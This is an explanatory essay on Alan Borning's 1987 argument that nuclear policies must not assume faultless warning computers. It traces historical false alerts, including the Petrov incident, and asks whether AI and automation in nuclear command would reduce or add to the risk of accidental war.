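# Alan Borning's 1987 argument about computers and nuclear war, and its return in debates on AI risk

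## What Borning argued in 1987, and who has cited it

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the computer scientist Alan Borning argued that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could responsibly adopt weapons or policies that assume the computers used to warn of a missile attack and carry orders to respond will work without failure. The twenty-page article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, so his readers were mainly other computing professionals. The computers he discussed are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, computers, links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Parts of his reasoning have reappeared in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), though not always with his name attached.

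### The author and the occasion

Borning was a computer scientist, not a weapons specialist. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1979 under Terry Winograd and taught at the University of Washington from 1980 to 2016. Most of the work listed in his *Abbreviated Vita* is on constraint-based programming, in which the programmer states relations that must hold and the computer works out how to keep them true. On his university page, *Alan Borning -- Biography*, he describes himself as a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). He sat on its board from 1983 to 1987.

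CPSR grew out of a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started in 1981 because they feared nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, describe an early debate among its members over whether to oppose military computing on moral and political grounds or only on technical ones. Brian Cantwell Smith, the group's first president, wanted technical arguments, above all about the limits of computers. Borning's article also sticks to technical arguments until near the end.

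Every version of Borning's paper starts from false alerts, which are warnings of attack when no attack is under way. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) produced several in 1979 and 1980. Borning did some of the original research for a graduate seminar on the subject in autumn 1982. Over the next few years, new missiles and new plans for using them made the question more urgent.

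### Warning times and launch on warning

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of its engine seconds after launch, though computers take minutes to turn the raw data into a warning. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missile within 15 minutes of launch. Missiles from submarines off the coast arrive sooner. The Soviet leadership would have had 12 minutes or less to respond to American Pershing II missiles launched from Western Europe.

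American procedure called for two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to confirm an attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Its value depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each system gives a false warning in one hour out of 10,000. If their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. If a common cause can upset both, this calculation does not hold. Borning accepted that "under normal circumstances" the chance of a double error was very small. The rule also delays confirmation, because radar detects the missile later than the satellite does.

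That problem matters most under a policy of launch on warning, which means firing retaliatory missiles on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after confirming it. The case for launching early was that missiles had become more accurate. Half the warheads of the old American Titan II would land within 1,300 metres of the target. The reported figure was 280 metres for the newer Minuteman III and about 30 for the Pershing II. Planners on both sides worried that missiles in fixed silos would not survive a first strike. If a country fired on warning, the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos.

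General Ellis of the US Strategic Air Command had told the Senate that launch on warning was an option "we have and must maintain". Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified in 1985 that the United States was "operationally geared" for it, whatever its declared doctrine. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in 1983 that his country was adopting it, although Soviet officials had earlier threatened to. Borning expected that any country adopting the policy would activate it only in a crisis. He objected that this amounts to admitting that nobody fully trusts the warning system, and that it means relying on a doubtful system when caution is most needed.

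### The argument in steps

Borning starts from the premise that a system whose failure could help bring on a nuclear war must meet a higher standard of reliability than any other computer system, because the disaster would be so great. He therefore tries to show only "considerable doubt that adequate reliability can be achieved", which he considers enough given the stakes. He says that he will not try to prove that failures will occur. He does not specify numerically what level of reliability would be adequate.

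Borning's doubt comes first from how complex systems fail. Engineers can make single components very reliable and add spares for those that break, but the spares make the whole system more complicated. Before the first space shuttle launch, a repair to an earlier timing bug created a 1-in-67 chance that the craft's redundant computers would start up out of step, and the launch was delayed. The fault was possible only because there were several computers to synchronize. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, one fire in a cable tray disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Borning concludes that we should distrust very small failure probabilities when they assume failures are independent, an assumption that dual phenomenology also relies on. Repairs are not a reliable solution either, and he cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of software fixes introduce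 a new error.

Long use ordinarily reveals such faults, but the American and Soviet systems would get a proper test only if the two countries went through many severe crises. So far as the public record showed, the two systems had never been on high alert at the same time, and American officers had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the highest of their three levels of emergency consultation.

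People might still catch computer errors, as they did in 1979 and 1980, and Borning gives them full credit for that. But they had time to notice a problem, and no crisis gave them reason to believe what their screens showed. Borning expected people's judgment to be poorer in a confrontation, when they would have less time and more reason to believe the screens.

A crisis also changes the system itself. When one side puts its bombers on alert, the other can see it and may respond in kind, so Borning treats the two arsenals as a single system that becomes more tightly coupled as tension rises. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part spreads before people can stop it. His example is the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when four reports coincided: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot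 down, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. None of the reports was a computer error, and none needed to cause much alarm on its own, but together they reportedly made an American general fear that they would set off NATO's war plan.

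Borning concludes that policies that require faultless computers are irresponsible. He accepts that engineering can help. NORAD had clear room for improvement, since its main computers were of 1960s design and in 1980 it was still sending attack data without standard error checks. He also welcomed permissive action links, the locks that keep a weapon from arming until a higher authority sends a code. But he argues that such improvements, however many are made, can only make computers fail less often and "cannot ensure that they will always function correctly". He therefore looks for the remedy "in the political, human realm".

 

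That last step is the least secure. If computers cannot be perfect, policies that require perfection are bad, but that does not show which policy is best. Waiting is also dangerous, because a country that rides out an attack may lose the means to retaliate. Borning describes Blair's proposal of "no immediate second use", under which a country would withhold any nuclear reply for 24 hours, and acknowledges that American communications might not last that long. But he never weighs the danger of a mistaken launch against the danger of a failed deterrent. Someone who feared a failed deterrent more could accept all his premises about computers and still want the option of launching early.

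He was also more moderate about the size of the risk than a quick reading suggests. CPSR said in a 1982 newspaper advertisement that computer failure or human error, "singly or in combination", could accidentally trigger a nuclear war. But Borning thought a war caused by one isolated computer or operator error was "probably not a primary risk" compared with other dangers. He feared combinations of an international crisis, alerts that feed on each other, bad design, a broken part and a human mistake.

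### From a 1984 talk to a US-Soviet book

Borning presented a preliminary version in 1984 at the fourth congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, whose *Report* printed it that October. A small magazine, *Computers and People* (1985), ran a version the following January. This early text is blunter than the 1987 article. Borning writes of launch on warning that "in my opinion, it is simply not an acceptable policy". The 1987 article omits that sentence. In it, he calls the policy controversial and leaves readers to judge it from his argument.

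Borning also changed his list of the causes of failure. In the early text, the list runs from broken hardware to human error, and he discusses specifications, which state what a system should do in each circumstance, only later, as a problem for mathematical proofs about programs. In the 1987 article, he puts faulty specifications first and calls them perhaps the most pernicious errors of all. The article also adds sections on limited nuclear war and on planned weapons such as the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed missile shield.

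A shorter chapter, also titled *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, followed in *Breakthrough*, a book by Soviet and Western scholars that Anatoly Gromyko and Martin Hellman edited in 1988. Borning reaches the same conclusion there, but he asks about policies "which could result in an accidental nuclear war, should a computer system fail", whereas in 1987 he had asked about policies that assume computers never fail. The 1988 wording is much broader and might cover any nuclear force on alert, so it matters which version a reader quotes. Borning could not establish in any of the three versions whether Soviet warning systems had failed as the American ones had.

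### Who has cited it

There is little documentation of who has cited the 1987 article. Academic Influence's page *Alan H. Borning* lists roughly 61 citations for it, about as many as for his 1996 technical paper on solving inequality constraints. The philosopher James Fetzer, a critic of the idea that programs can be proved correct, lists it among the references of an article on the limits of knowledge of computer-based systems. Finn and DuPont list both the 1984 and 1987 texts as documents in the history of CPSR.

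The clearest link to present-day AI risk comes from Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. They quote Borning to show that people worried about computers in nuclear forces as early as the 1980s. The quotation is the one-sentence summary printed under the title of *Computer system reliability and nuclear war*, which is also the abstract on the publisher's page. The summary's only claim is that it is appropriate to examine whether these systems can do their job. Elsewhere in the chapter, they argue that extra automation and fail-safe devices can raise the overall risk by adding complexity. Borning made a very similar point, but they credit normal accident theory for it.

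### Similar arguments in the same years

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that complex, tightly coupled systems will produce accidents nobody anticipated, a view known as normal accident theory. Borning cites him and remarks that the theory fits nuclear command. He took the example of the swans over Turkey from Paul Bracken's 1983 book on the control of nuclear forces, and he refers readers to Bracken for the idea that two arsenals can act as one system. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described the apparatus in Bracken's book as "preternaturally sensitive and alert". A later author who warns of coupled alerts may well have taken the idea from Bracken or Perrow rather than from Borning.

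Others came to it from computing. David Parnas, whom Borning thanks for his help, resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1985 and argued that its software could never be trustworthy. Borning also cites Smith (1985), a paper on the limits of correctness proofs prepared for the physicians' next congress, a year after Borning's talk. In 1984 Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman had warned that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". Suchman had thus published a version of the argument about two years before the *Communications* article, so Borning's influence isn't needed to explain her later writing on autonomous weapons.

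Henry Thompson, in Edinburgh, argued in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that no existing computer could reliably make the decisions that launch on warning requires. Masoud Yazdani and Blay Whitby, also in Britain, wrote about AI and accidental nuclear war. Virginia Schaefer's *'Launch On Warning'* had raised the danger of computer error in a magazine for activist scientists before Borning published anything on it. One issue of the RISKS Forum (1985), an electronic digest on computer hazards, carried two more contributions on the theme, one by Cliff Johnson, whom Borning also thanks. Anyone studying the period will come across the same events without reading Borning. For example, SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute, devotes a chapter of its volume on AI and nuclear risk to Cold War lessons for automation.

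Even a work that shares an anecdote with Borning may have found it elsewhere. His best-known example is the false alert of 1960, when a radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. *Man and Machine* (2013) uses the same story to discuss trust in AI, but according to *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), it was already in Glenford Myers's 1976 textbook. Borning's own sources for it include a 1962 book by Edmund Berkeley. Berkeley also edited *Computers and People*, where he published Borning's early text and retold the moonrise story in an editorial on the facing page.

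## False alerts and the Petrov incident

The best-documented failure in Borning's article is the American alert of 3 June 1980, which began with a routine check on communication lines. NORAD analysed the data from all the warning sensors and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. To test the lines, it also sent them a constant stream of filler messages. These had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

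Then a 46-cent chip failed in the computer that assembled the messages. Borning wrote that the computer began filling the "missiles detected" field with random digits. But his main source, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reported that the stray digit was always a 2 and that only its position and destination were random, so a count of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200. The messages carried no check digits, which would have let a receiving computer detect that a message had changed on the way.

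### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Pavel Podvig (2023) reconstructed the night from declassified records. At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly already landed.

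At 2:39 the Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level of emergency consultation. Ten minutes later he raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle level, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

Borning wrote that the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but it lasted about ten times as long. In *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display and that SAC's alert ended a minute later. Borning's figure may come from an all-clear that NORAD gave about three minutes in. If anything, the correction helps his argument. He took some comfort from the time the procedures gave people to notice an error, but a missile from the Soviet Union would have landed before this alert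 officially ended.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had dismissed the data within minutes. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from one command post to another. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they showed no missiles, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

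Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the higher-level conference, since NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes before it began. He suspects the officers followed their checklists over their own judgment. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC sent its crews back to their bombers.

NORAD then changed the format of the filler messages, added check digits, and installed a display of its own outgoing data. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. The diagnosis was still not quite complete. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again.

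### A simulated attack and a rising moon

The false alert of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because the data came from a simulation of a Soviet attack. Borning blamed human error: someone had fed a test tape into a computer connected to the live warning system. The National Security Archive disputes the tape story. Software for testing NORAD's computers was running, and its simulated attack somehow reached the regular displays. NORAD's commander was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call reporting 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

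An illogical pattern exposed the 1980 error, but an officer looking for one in a realistic simulation would not have found it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

On 5 October 1960, the radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the warning system put the certainty of a massive attack at 99.9 per cent because its designers had not allowed for the moon. The alert did not involve a broken part or a misplaced test. In 1979 and 1980, officers could expose the false data by checking the sensors, but in 1960 the mistake came from the sensor itself, and checking the same radar again would have shown the same echo.

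### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Borning had no confirmed Soviet failures to compare with the American ones, and he doubted that the Soviet government would admit to any. His best evidence was indirect. Soviet forces had shot down an airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, on 1 September 1983, which seemed to him to indicate problems in Soviet command and control. The Petrov incident, which would have given him a Soviet example, occurred 25 days after the airliner was shot down.

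Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The system signalled one launch from the United States, then four more. Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning, mostly from his later interviews. He did not think the United States would start a war with so few missiles, or from a single base. He had no confirmation from radar or telescopes. He was also suspicious because the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which he did not think it could reach in such conditions. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

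Some of these reasons were better than others. Soviet radars could detect warheads only about 15 minutes before they landed, so the lack of radar confirmation in the first few minutes was weak evidence of a false alert. The small number of missiles was stronger evidence, but it depended on the assumption that an American attack would be large. Borning describes how US policy had moved from a single all-out response towards selective strikes. A war was unlikely to begin with five missiles, but American planners had not ruled out small attacks.

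The usual explanation of the alarm is sunlight. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol's *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), the satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, through a great deal of air. The Soviet designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana could line up. High clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, could then reflect it into the infrared sensors. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits what happened next. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, over the Atlantic, to view the same fields from a different angle.

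The Petrov incident closely resembles the moonrise incident, since in both a natural source produced a signal that the designers had not expected. It also resembles the June 1980 incident, because in both a precaution contributed to a false alert. The filler messages were supposed to show that the lines worked, and the grazing angle was supposed to keep sunlight out.

### What rests on Petrov's word

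The incident stayed secret for about ten years, so Borning could not have drawn on it in 1987. The first known public mention came in 1993 from Yuri Votintsev, the retired commander of Soviet missile defence units. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical essay from a Russian research centre, traces it to an interview, while Chatham House refers to his memoirs. The Moscow Times (2017) also dates the end of the secrecy to 1993, but the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* dates it to the mid-1990s, when Russian journalists found Petrov. Wider coverage came in 1998. Pedersen (2003) lists a *Daily Mail* report of 7 October that year, one from BBC News two weeks later, and one in the *Washington Post* the following February.

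Sources other than Petrov confirm that the satellites produced a false alarm. Votintsev disclosed it, and another retired general, Vasily Lata, has discussed its causes. But Petrov is the main source for what he thought and did in the bunker, and his accounts vary. According to the PIR Center, he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use reports from the operators watching the monitors, and in others that their failure to see any launch helped him decide. Secondary accounts differ too. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, whereas Petrov told the news agency TASS that he telephoned his command two minutes later to report a computer failure. The PIR Center essay goes too far in treating the night as routine, since it relies heavily on Lata's letters, but the inconsistencies it lists are a good reason to be cautious about relying on any single detail.

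Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. According to the PIR Center, protocol required the headquarters to check the alarm against other sensors before passing it on. Lata said that the satellites were still on trial and outside the control loop, but Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union had brought them into its command system that year, and think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. In Chatham House's view, Soviet forces were probably not set to launch on warning in any case, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If so, a mistaken confirmation from Petrov might have led to a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to receive a launch order, but a war would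 have required several more mistakes.

The Petrov incident adds a Soviet example of a false alert to Borning's argument, but it does not show that one man prevented a nuclear war. A single case also cannot show how often Soviet systems failed or what another officer would have done. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

The case is also weak evidence against Borning's prediction that officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning when tension was high. Relations were very bad in September 1983, and Petrov dismissed the warning anyway. The evidence is weak because the two countries were not in an open confrontation with their forces on high alert, which was the situation that worried Borning most.

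### A person in charge, or better sensors

People who want a human to make nuclear decisions cite Petrov because he drew on knowledge the software lacked. Chatham House points to his understanding of strategy and his engineer's distrust of the computer. It concedes that programmers could include the number of missiles in a warning algorithm, but doubts that they could anticipate everything else. Podvig is less confident in people. He concludes from June 1980 that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything", since officers with direct access to satellite and radar data still gave great weight to a display of random numbers.

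The 1983 incident also supports the case for better technology. A second viewing angle would probably have exposed the reflection, and Russian engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such events. Nearly two decades after the incident, Podvig (2002) judged in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches. The two uses of the story are compatible, because a person can correct a false alert only with some evidence that does not share its error, and better sensors can supply that evidence.

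### How much to believe an alert

How likely an alert is to be real depends partly on how often the sensors make mistakes and partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. Suppose that in calm times the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in 10 million, or roughly one attack in 1,100 years. Suppose also that the sensors never miss an attack, and that each gives a false warning in one hour out of 10,000. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a warning is real as

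p / (p + f(1 − p)),

where p is the chance of an attack before the warning and f is the chance of a false warning when there is no attack.

With one sensor, a false warning is 1,000 times more likely than an attack, so a warning has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If two independent sensors both give a warning, f falls to one in 100 million, and the probability that the warning is real rises to 91 per cent. But if one in every 100 of each sensor's false warnings has a cause that also triggers the other sensor, both will be wrong together about once in a million hours. This small overlap removes most of the value of the second sensor, because the probability drops to 9 per cent.

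For a crisis, suppose that the chance of an attack rises to one in 10,000 per hour while the sensors stay the same.

| Source of the warning | Chance it is real, calm | Chance it is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors | 91% | 99.99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false warnings shared | 9% | 99% |

An officer should probably dismiss a double warning in calm times, but in a crisis the same warning looks almost certain to be real, even though the equipment is no better. The crisis figures are correct only if an attack has become 1,000 times more likely. An officer who overestimates the danger by a factor of ten will overestimate the odds that the alert is real by the same factor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* likewise notes that it was fortunate that tensions were low in 1979, and that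 another false alarm might come at a worse time.

The assumed error rate makes the sensors look more reliable than they were. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 on possible threats to North America, or about one every 90 hours. Four threat assessment conferences took place in the same period, about one every 3,300 hours, and no conference of either kind involved an actual attack.

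The example also shows why repeated checks can mislead. The South China Morning Post reports that more than 30 computer checks confirmed the supposed attack in 1983. If they all used the same satellite data, they could have caught a computing error but could not have revealed that the satellite had detected sunlight rather than missiles.

### Whether AI would reduce false alerts

The argument for using AI in warning systems is that it could make false warnings rarer. A machine-learning program, which finds patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules, might learn to tell a reflection from a missile's exhaust and remove the false track before it reached a command post. Another might flag a faulty sensor by comparing its behaviour with its past behaviour and with the other sensors. In June 1980, such a program could have detected that messages reporting thousands of missiles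 did not match the satellites and radars, which showed none. If it had done so within seconds, officers would have had more time to think.

Everyday false signals are well documented. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in those 18 months, each with a harmless cause. According to Forden and colleagues, by 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena, which could help in designing new systems.

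The objection is that the dangerous cases are rare, so there is very little real data on them. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. A program trained before September 1983 would have had few or no examples of sunlight reflecting off high clouds at that angle. Engineers can simulate rare events, but only those they think of. Missile tests provide real exhaust signatures, but recognizing a missile is sometimes not enough. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the apparent path of one led to a threat assessment conference. The sensors had correctly detected missiles, but the officers still had to decide what the launch meant.

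A filter can also remove the warning of a real attack. Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to cause a real one to be ignored, and a program trained almost entirely on harmless signals could make that mistake automatically. Some of the known failures could be fixed without machine learning. For example, check digits and a different message format dealt with the weakness that NORAD found in 1980.

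How engineers connect the AI to the sensors may matter more than its accuracy. If one program merges the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, a fault in that program can corrupt both, and the two sensors no longer provide independent evidence. Borning saw a version of this danger in the automatic "data fusion" systems of the 1980s, which would leave people less time to check the results and would typically give no sign that they had exceeded their limits. Podvig adds that a telephone call to NORAD would help little if nobody there knew how the program had produced its assessment. A program that screens each sensor's data separately and leaves the original readings visible would avoid much of this problem, but officers would have more data to interpret in the same few minutes.

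## Human control of nuclear and autonomous weapons

By the mid-1980s American command posts were receiving more data than people could combine by hand, and a defence industry manager whom Borning quotes thought only "fully automated methods" could handle it. Borning understood why, but he expected this automated data fusion to leave officers too little time to check the computer.

Borning did not have much confidence in people either. He cited the effects of stress and worrying figures on alcohol and drug abuse among soldiers with access to nuclear weapons. In his account, a person is a useful check on a computer only if they have enough time and composure to disagree with it.

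### Systems that left no time to decide

The Strategic Defense Initiative was Borning's most extreme example. The planned system would have attacked Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, so it would have had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. He saw virtually no possibility that national leaders could decide in that time.

Borning acknowledged that a missile shield that switched itself on by mistake would do less harm than a missile fired by mistake, but he worried about what might follow. The Pentagon would probably connect the shield to the rest of its nuclear forces, some of the proposed defences were nuclear, and the Soviet Union might not quickly tell a submarine-launched interceptor from an attack. General Abrahamson, who ran the programme, suggested placing important parts under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning replied that a crisis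 was the worst time for an accidental activation, the same objection he made to launch on warning.

His other example was the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed in 1983. It was meant to produce a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system that would suggest courses of action and send out orders. The plan relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Borning expected such a program to be useful only in situations the specialists had anticipated. This objection is weaker now, since current AI models learn from data and often handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. He also complained that the machine doesn't signal its limits, an objection that holds up better because a model can give a wrong answer as fluently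 as a right one.

A person can also remain in the system but have almost nothing to decide. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed launching about 50 missiles on satellite warning. Planners would fix the response beforehand, and the national leadership would only confirm that a massive attack was under way. In a lawsuit pending when Borning wrote, the plaintiff argued that launch on warning unlawfully gave the president's powers to subordinates, because the president would have no time to use them.

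### Automation bias

Borning attributed over-reliance on computers mainly to haste and stress. Later researchers found that people defer to machines even when there is little haste or stress. They called this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to overlook things the machine fails to detect.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of officers, a short introduction to an AI system could make them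 worse at checking it. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about who trusts AI too much than about how often a trained crew would.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies the worry to nuclear warning, where the next officer in Petrov's position might believe the machine. It also describes a case in which the error came from the people who supplied the data. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and fed it selective information that tended to confirm what Soviet officials already believed about American aggressiveness. VRYAN could not launch weapons, but its results made its users' fears look like the product of calculation. They contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during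 a NATO exercise.

### Promises to keep a human in charge

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Schwartz and Horowitz's list of states that have done so does not include Russia. The UN General Assembly has since passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

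These commitments are political promises without inspection, and they cover only the final decision. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains why that is not enough in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, where it can affect how leaders detect a threat, read a warning and judge an enemy's intentions. Williams finds it unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on assessments written by AI, or need AI to keep up with the pace it has set. A president could approve a launch while relying on AI in this way and still keep the 2024 promise.

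This extends Borning's worry about data fusion to the whole process of forming a judgment. It is hard to say how far it describes American nuclear forces today, because Williams's evidence of AI in use comes from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran, and governments publish little about their nuclear systems.

Williams recommends fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear systems for ways they might cause accidental or unauthorized use. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for turning the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A review could test whether an officer would have enough evidence and time to reach the opposite conclusion without the AI's assessment, because otherwise the officer's approval adds very little protection.

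Even a person with good information and enough time may choose badly. Schwartz and Horowitz report a series of war games in which military officers, officials and academics faced a crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. Human control protects much better against a machine's mistake than against a person who has decided to strike.

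### The case for more automation

Hardly anyone wants a computer to decide on nuclear war. Supporters of AI in nuclear systems mostly want it for other tasks, such as searching for weaknesses in a country's own command network or interpreting sensor data faster so that people have more time to think. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI can make nuclear forces more stable, still insist on a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons.

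Faster analysis of warnings by AI would not necessarily give leaders more time to decide. If AI cut the analysis of a warning from four minutes to one, a government might give the president three more minutes, or it might lose the gain by accepting a posture that needs a faster response. New weapons could also leave leaders less time. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could all shorten the time between warning and impact. For that reason, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States consider an automated system to guarantee retaliation.

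The Soviet Union had built a nearly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once officials switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Borning knew of no such system, but he guessed in a footnote that forces in a crisis might be put in a "fail-deadly" mode, in which they would fire if they heard nothing for long enough.

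A respectable argument for this design starts from Borning's own concerns. He wanted leaders never to feel that they must launch at once or lose the ability to retaliate. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even a successful first strike has less reason to fire on a warning. Dead Hand also waited for explosions, so sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip in a display computer would not have set it off.

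Its weakness is that the two conditions are not independent, because a nuclear explosion can cut communications. Borning describes a 1962 test in the Pacific whose electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, 800 miles away. One accidental detonation in the wrong place might therefore both trigger the sensors and cut off the leadership's communications. The outcome would then depend on the officer in the bunker, who would have good reason to think the war had started.

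### Whether an automated threat is more frightening

Borning treats loss of control as a defect, but it can be an advantage in nuclear brinkmanship as the economist Thomas Schelling described it. If two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer with orders to launch would not hold back for that reason unless someone had programmed it to.

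Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. In their story, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a version in which the warning did not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin explicitly threatened at least one nuclear strike if NATO ignored the warning. In some versions of this threat, Putin would decide whether to launch the strike, and in others an AI system would launch it automatically.

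In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, making the threat explicit raised the share who thought nuclear use likely if NATO crossed the line from 35 to 56 per cent, and cut support for crossing it from 54 to 45 per cent. When the computer was in charge instead of Putin, people put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent.

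This version explicitly stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording on 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

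| MPs' average answer | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

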